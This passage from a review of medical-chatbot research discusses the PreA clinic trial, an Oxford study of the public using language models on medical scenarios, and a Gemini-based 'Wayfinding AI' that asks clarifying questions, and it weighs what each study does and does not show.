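| Time with the specialist | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Ease of communication, rated by patients (out of 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Value of the report for coordinating care, rated by specialists (out of 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |

Patients who used PreA with help from staff had similar results to those who used it alone. The specialists took about 15 seconds to read PreA's report, so the chatbot saved them roughly a minute per patient. Patients spent more time answering questions overall, because the chat took three and a half minutes. The gain in coordination is less impressive than it looks, because the control group's report contained only the patient's age and sex.

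The trial is good evidence that an agent's questions can save a busy doctor time. It provides little evidence about whether they improve diagnosis, because Tao and colleagues never checked whether patients in one group received more correct diagnoses than those in another. They did compare the specialists' notes across the groups and found no detectable difference in the diagnoses, tests or treatments recorded. They take this as a sign that specialists weren't simply copying PreA, but it also means there is no sign that PreA's questions changed the specialists' conclusions.

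PreA's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's notes in 66.7% of the cases the researchers reviewed. In most of the other cases, the notes contained no diagnosis to compare, and outright disagreement was rare. But the specialist had read PreA's report before seeing the patient, so this agreement isn't an independent check of PreA's accuracy.

Before the trial, Tao and colleagues tried to improve PreA by training it on recordings of 515 real consultations, mostly from low-income regions. In tests with 300 simulated patients, experts rated the retrained version's history-taking at 3.86 out of 5, down from 4.56 for the original, and it often failed to offer a diagnosis or suggest a test when one was needed. The recorded consultations were short, averaging about 1.5 to 4 minutes depending on the region, and the model had learned the doctors' shortcuts. Real conversations are therefore not necessarily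 better training material than simulated ones.

### When the public uses a chatbot

Doctors saw every patient in these two clinic studies, but someone using a chatbot at home has to judge its answer alone. Bean and colleagues (2025), at the University of Oxford, studied this situation in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They randomly assigned members of the public to work through medical scenarios with or without a language model's help, and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

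According to the summary in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), the models were highly accurate when they received the scenarios directly. When people acted out the same scenarios with the same models, accuracy at identifying the condition fell by more than half, to the level of people without a model. Sayres and colleagues attribute the drop to users' difficulty in providing the necessary details.

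The models working directly from the scenarios had full information, so the fall resembles the losses in simulated interviews, except that here the models were talking to real people. The comparison with people who had no model shows that access to a knowledgeable chatbot may not help at all, but not whether a chatbot designed to ask more questions would have done better. Better questions could recover facts that the user left out, but they wouldn't help a user who received the right answer and didn't recognise it.

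Bean and colleagues also ran the task with simulated users, but the simulations did not predict the failures they found with people. Comparing simulated results with real ones tests simulation more directly than asking clinicians whether a simulated patient sounds realistic. Sayres and colleagues warn that automated evaluations may overestimate how much models help, because they rely on the assumption that users know which details to share. A person may not realise that a fact is relevant and so leave it out, while a simulator can pass it on because it is in the simulator's instructions.

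### An agent that asks compared with one that mostly doesn't

Sayres and colleagues came closest to testing the value of questions with real people. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a standard Google model, to ask for missing details, and called it the Wayfinding AI. Then 130 members of the public discussed their own health questions with both versions, in random order.

The Wayfinding AI's first reply contained a specific clarifying question in 87.7% of conversations, compared with 8.0% for the standard model. When people wanted to know the cause of a symptom, conversations with the Wayfinding AI were also longer (5.0 turns, compared with 3.3).

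Participants found the version that asked questions more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation, but when they compared the two directly, they had no clear preference about which to use in future. The higher ratings can't be attributed to the questions alone, because the Wayfinding AI also had a different screen layout, with its questions in one column and its best answer so far in another. Nobody checked whether either version's answers were correct, and people may like a chatbot that asks about their case even if its conclusions are no better.

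Smaller studies beforehand had suggested that the layout mattered. In one, the chatbot asked at least four questions before answering. All ten participants answered at least some of them, and eight preferred this to getting an answer immediately. In the next study, the chatbot gave a long answer with its questions within or after it. Only one participant in ten answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions or didn't think they needed a reply, and one participant described them as "just questions for me to ask myself."

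Real people may not answer even an excellent question if it comes at the end of a long response. Tests with simulated patients would probably have missed this problem, because simulated patients are instructed to answer whatever the agent asks. With real people, an agent that gives its best guess and then asks questions may get less information than one that asks first, although someone with an emergency can't wait four turns for advice.

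No published trial seems to have randomly assigned patients to an agent that asks questions or the same agent without questions, then compared the accuracy of the diagnoses or urgency advice. Researchers could run such a trial with existing methods by giving both versions the same screen layout, letting patients describe their own complaints, and checking the results against medical records eight weeks later, as Brodeur and colleagues did.
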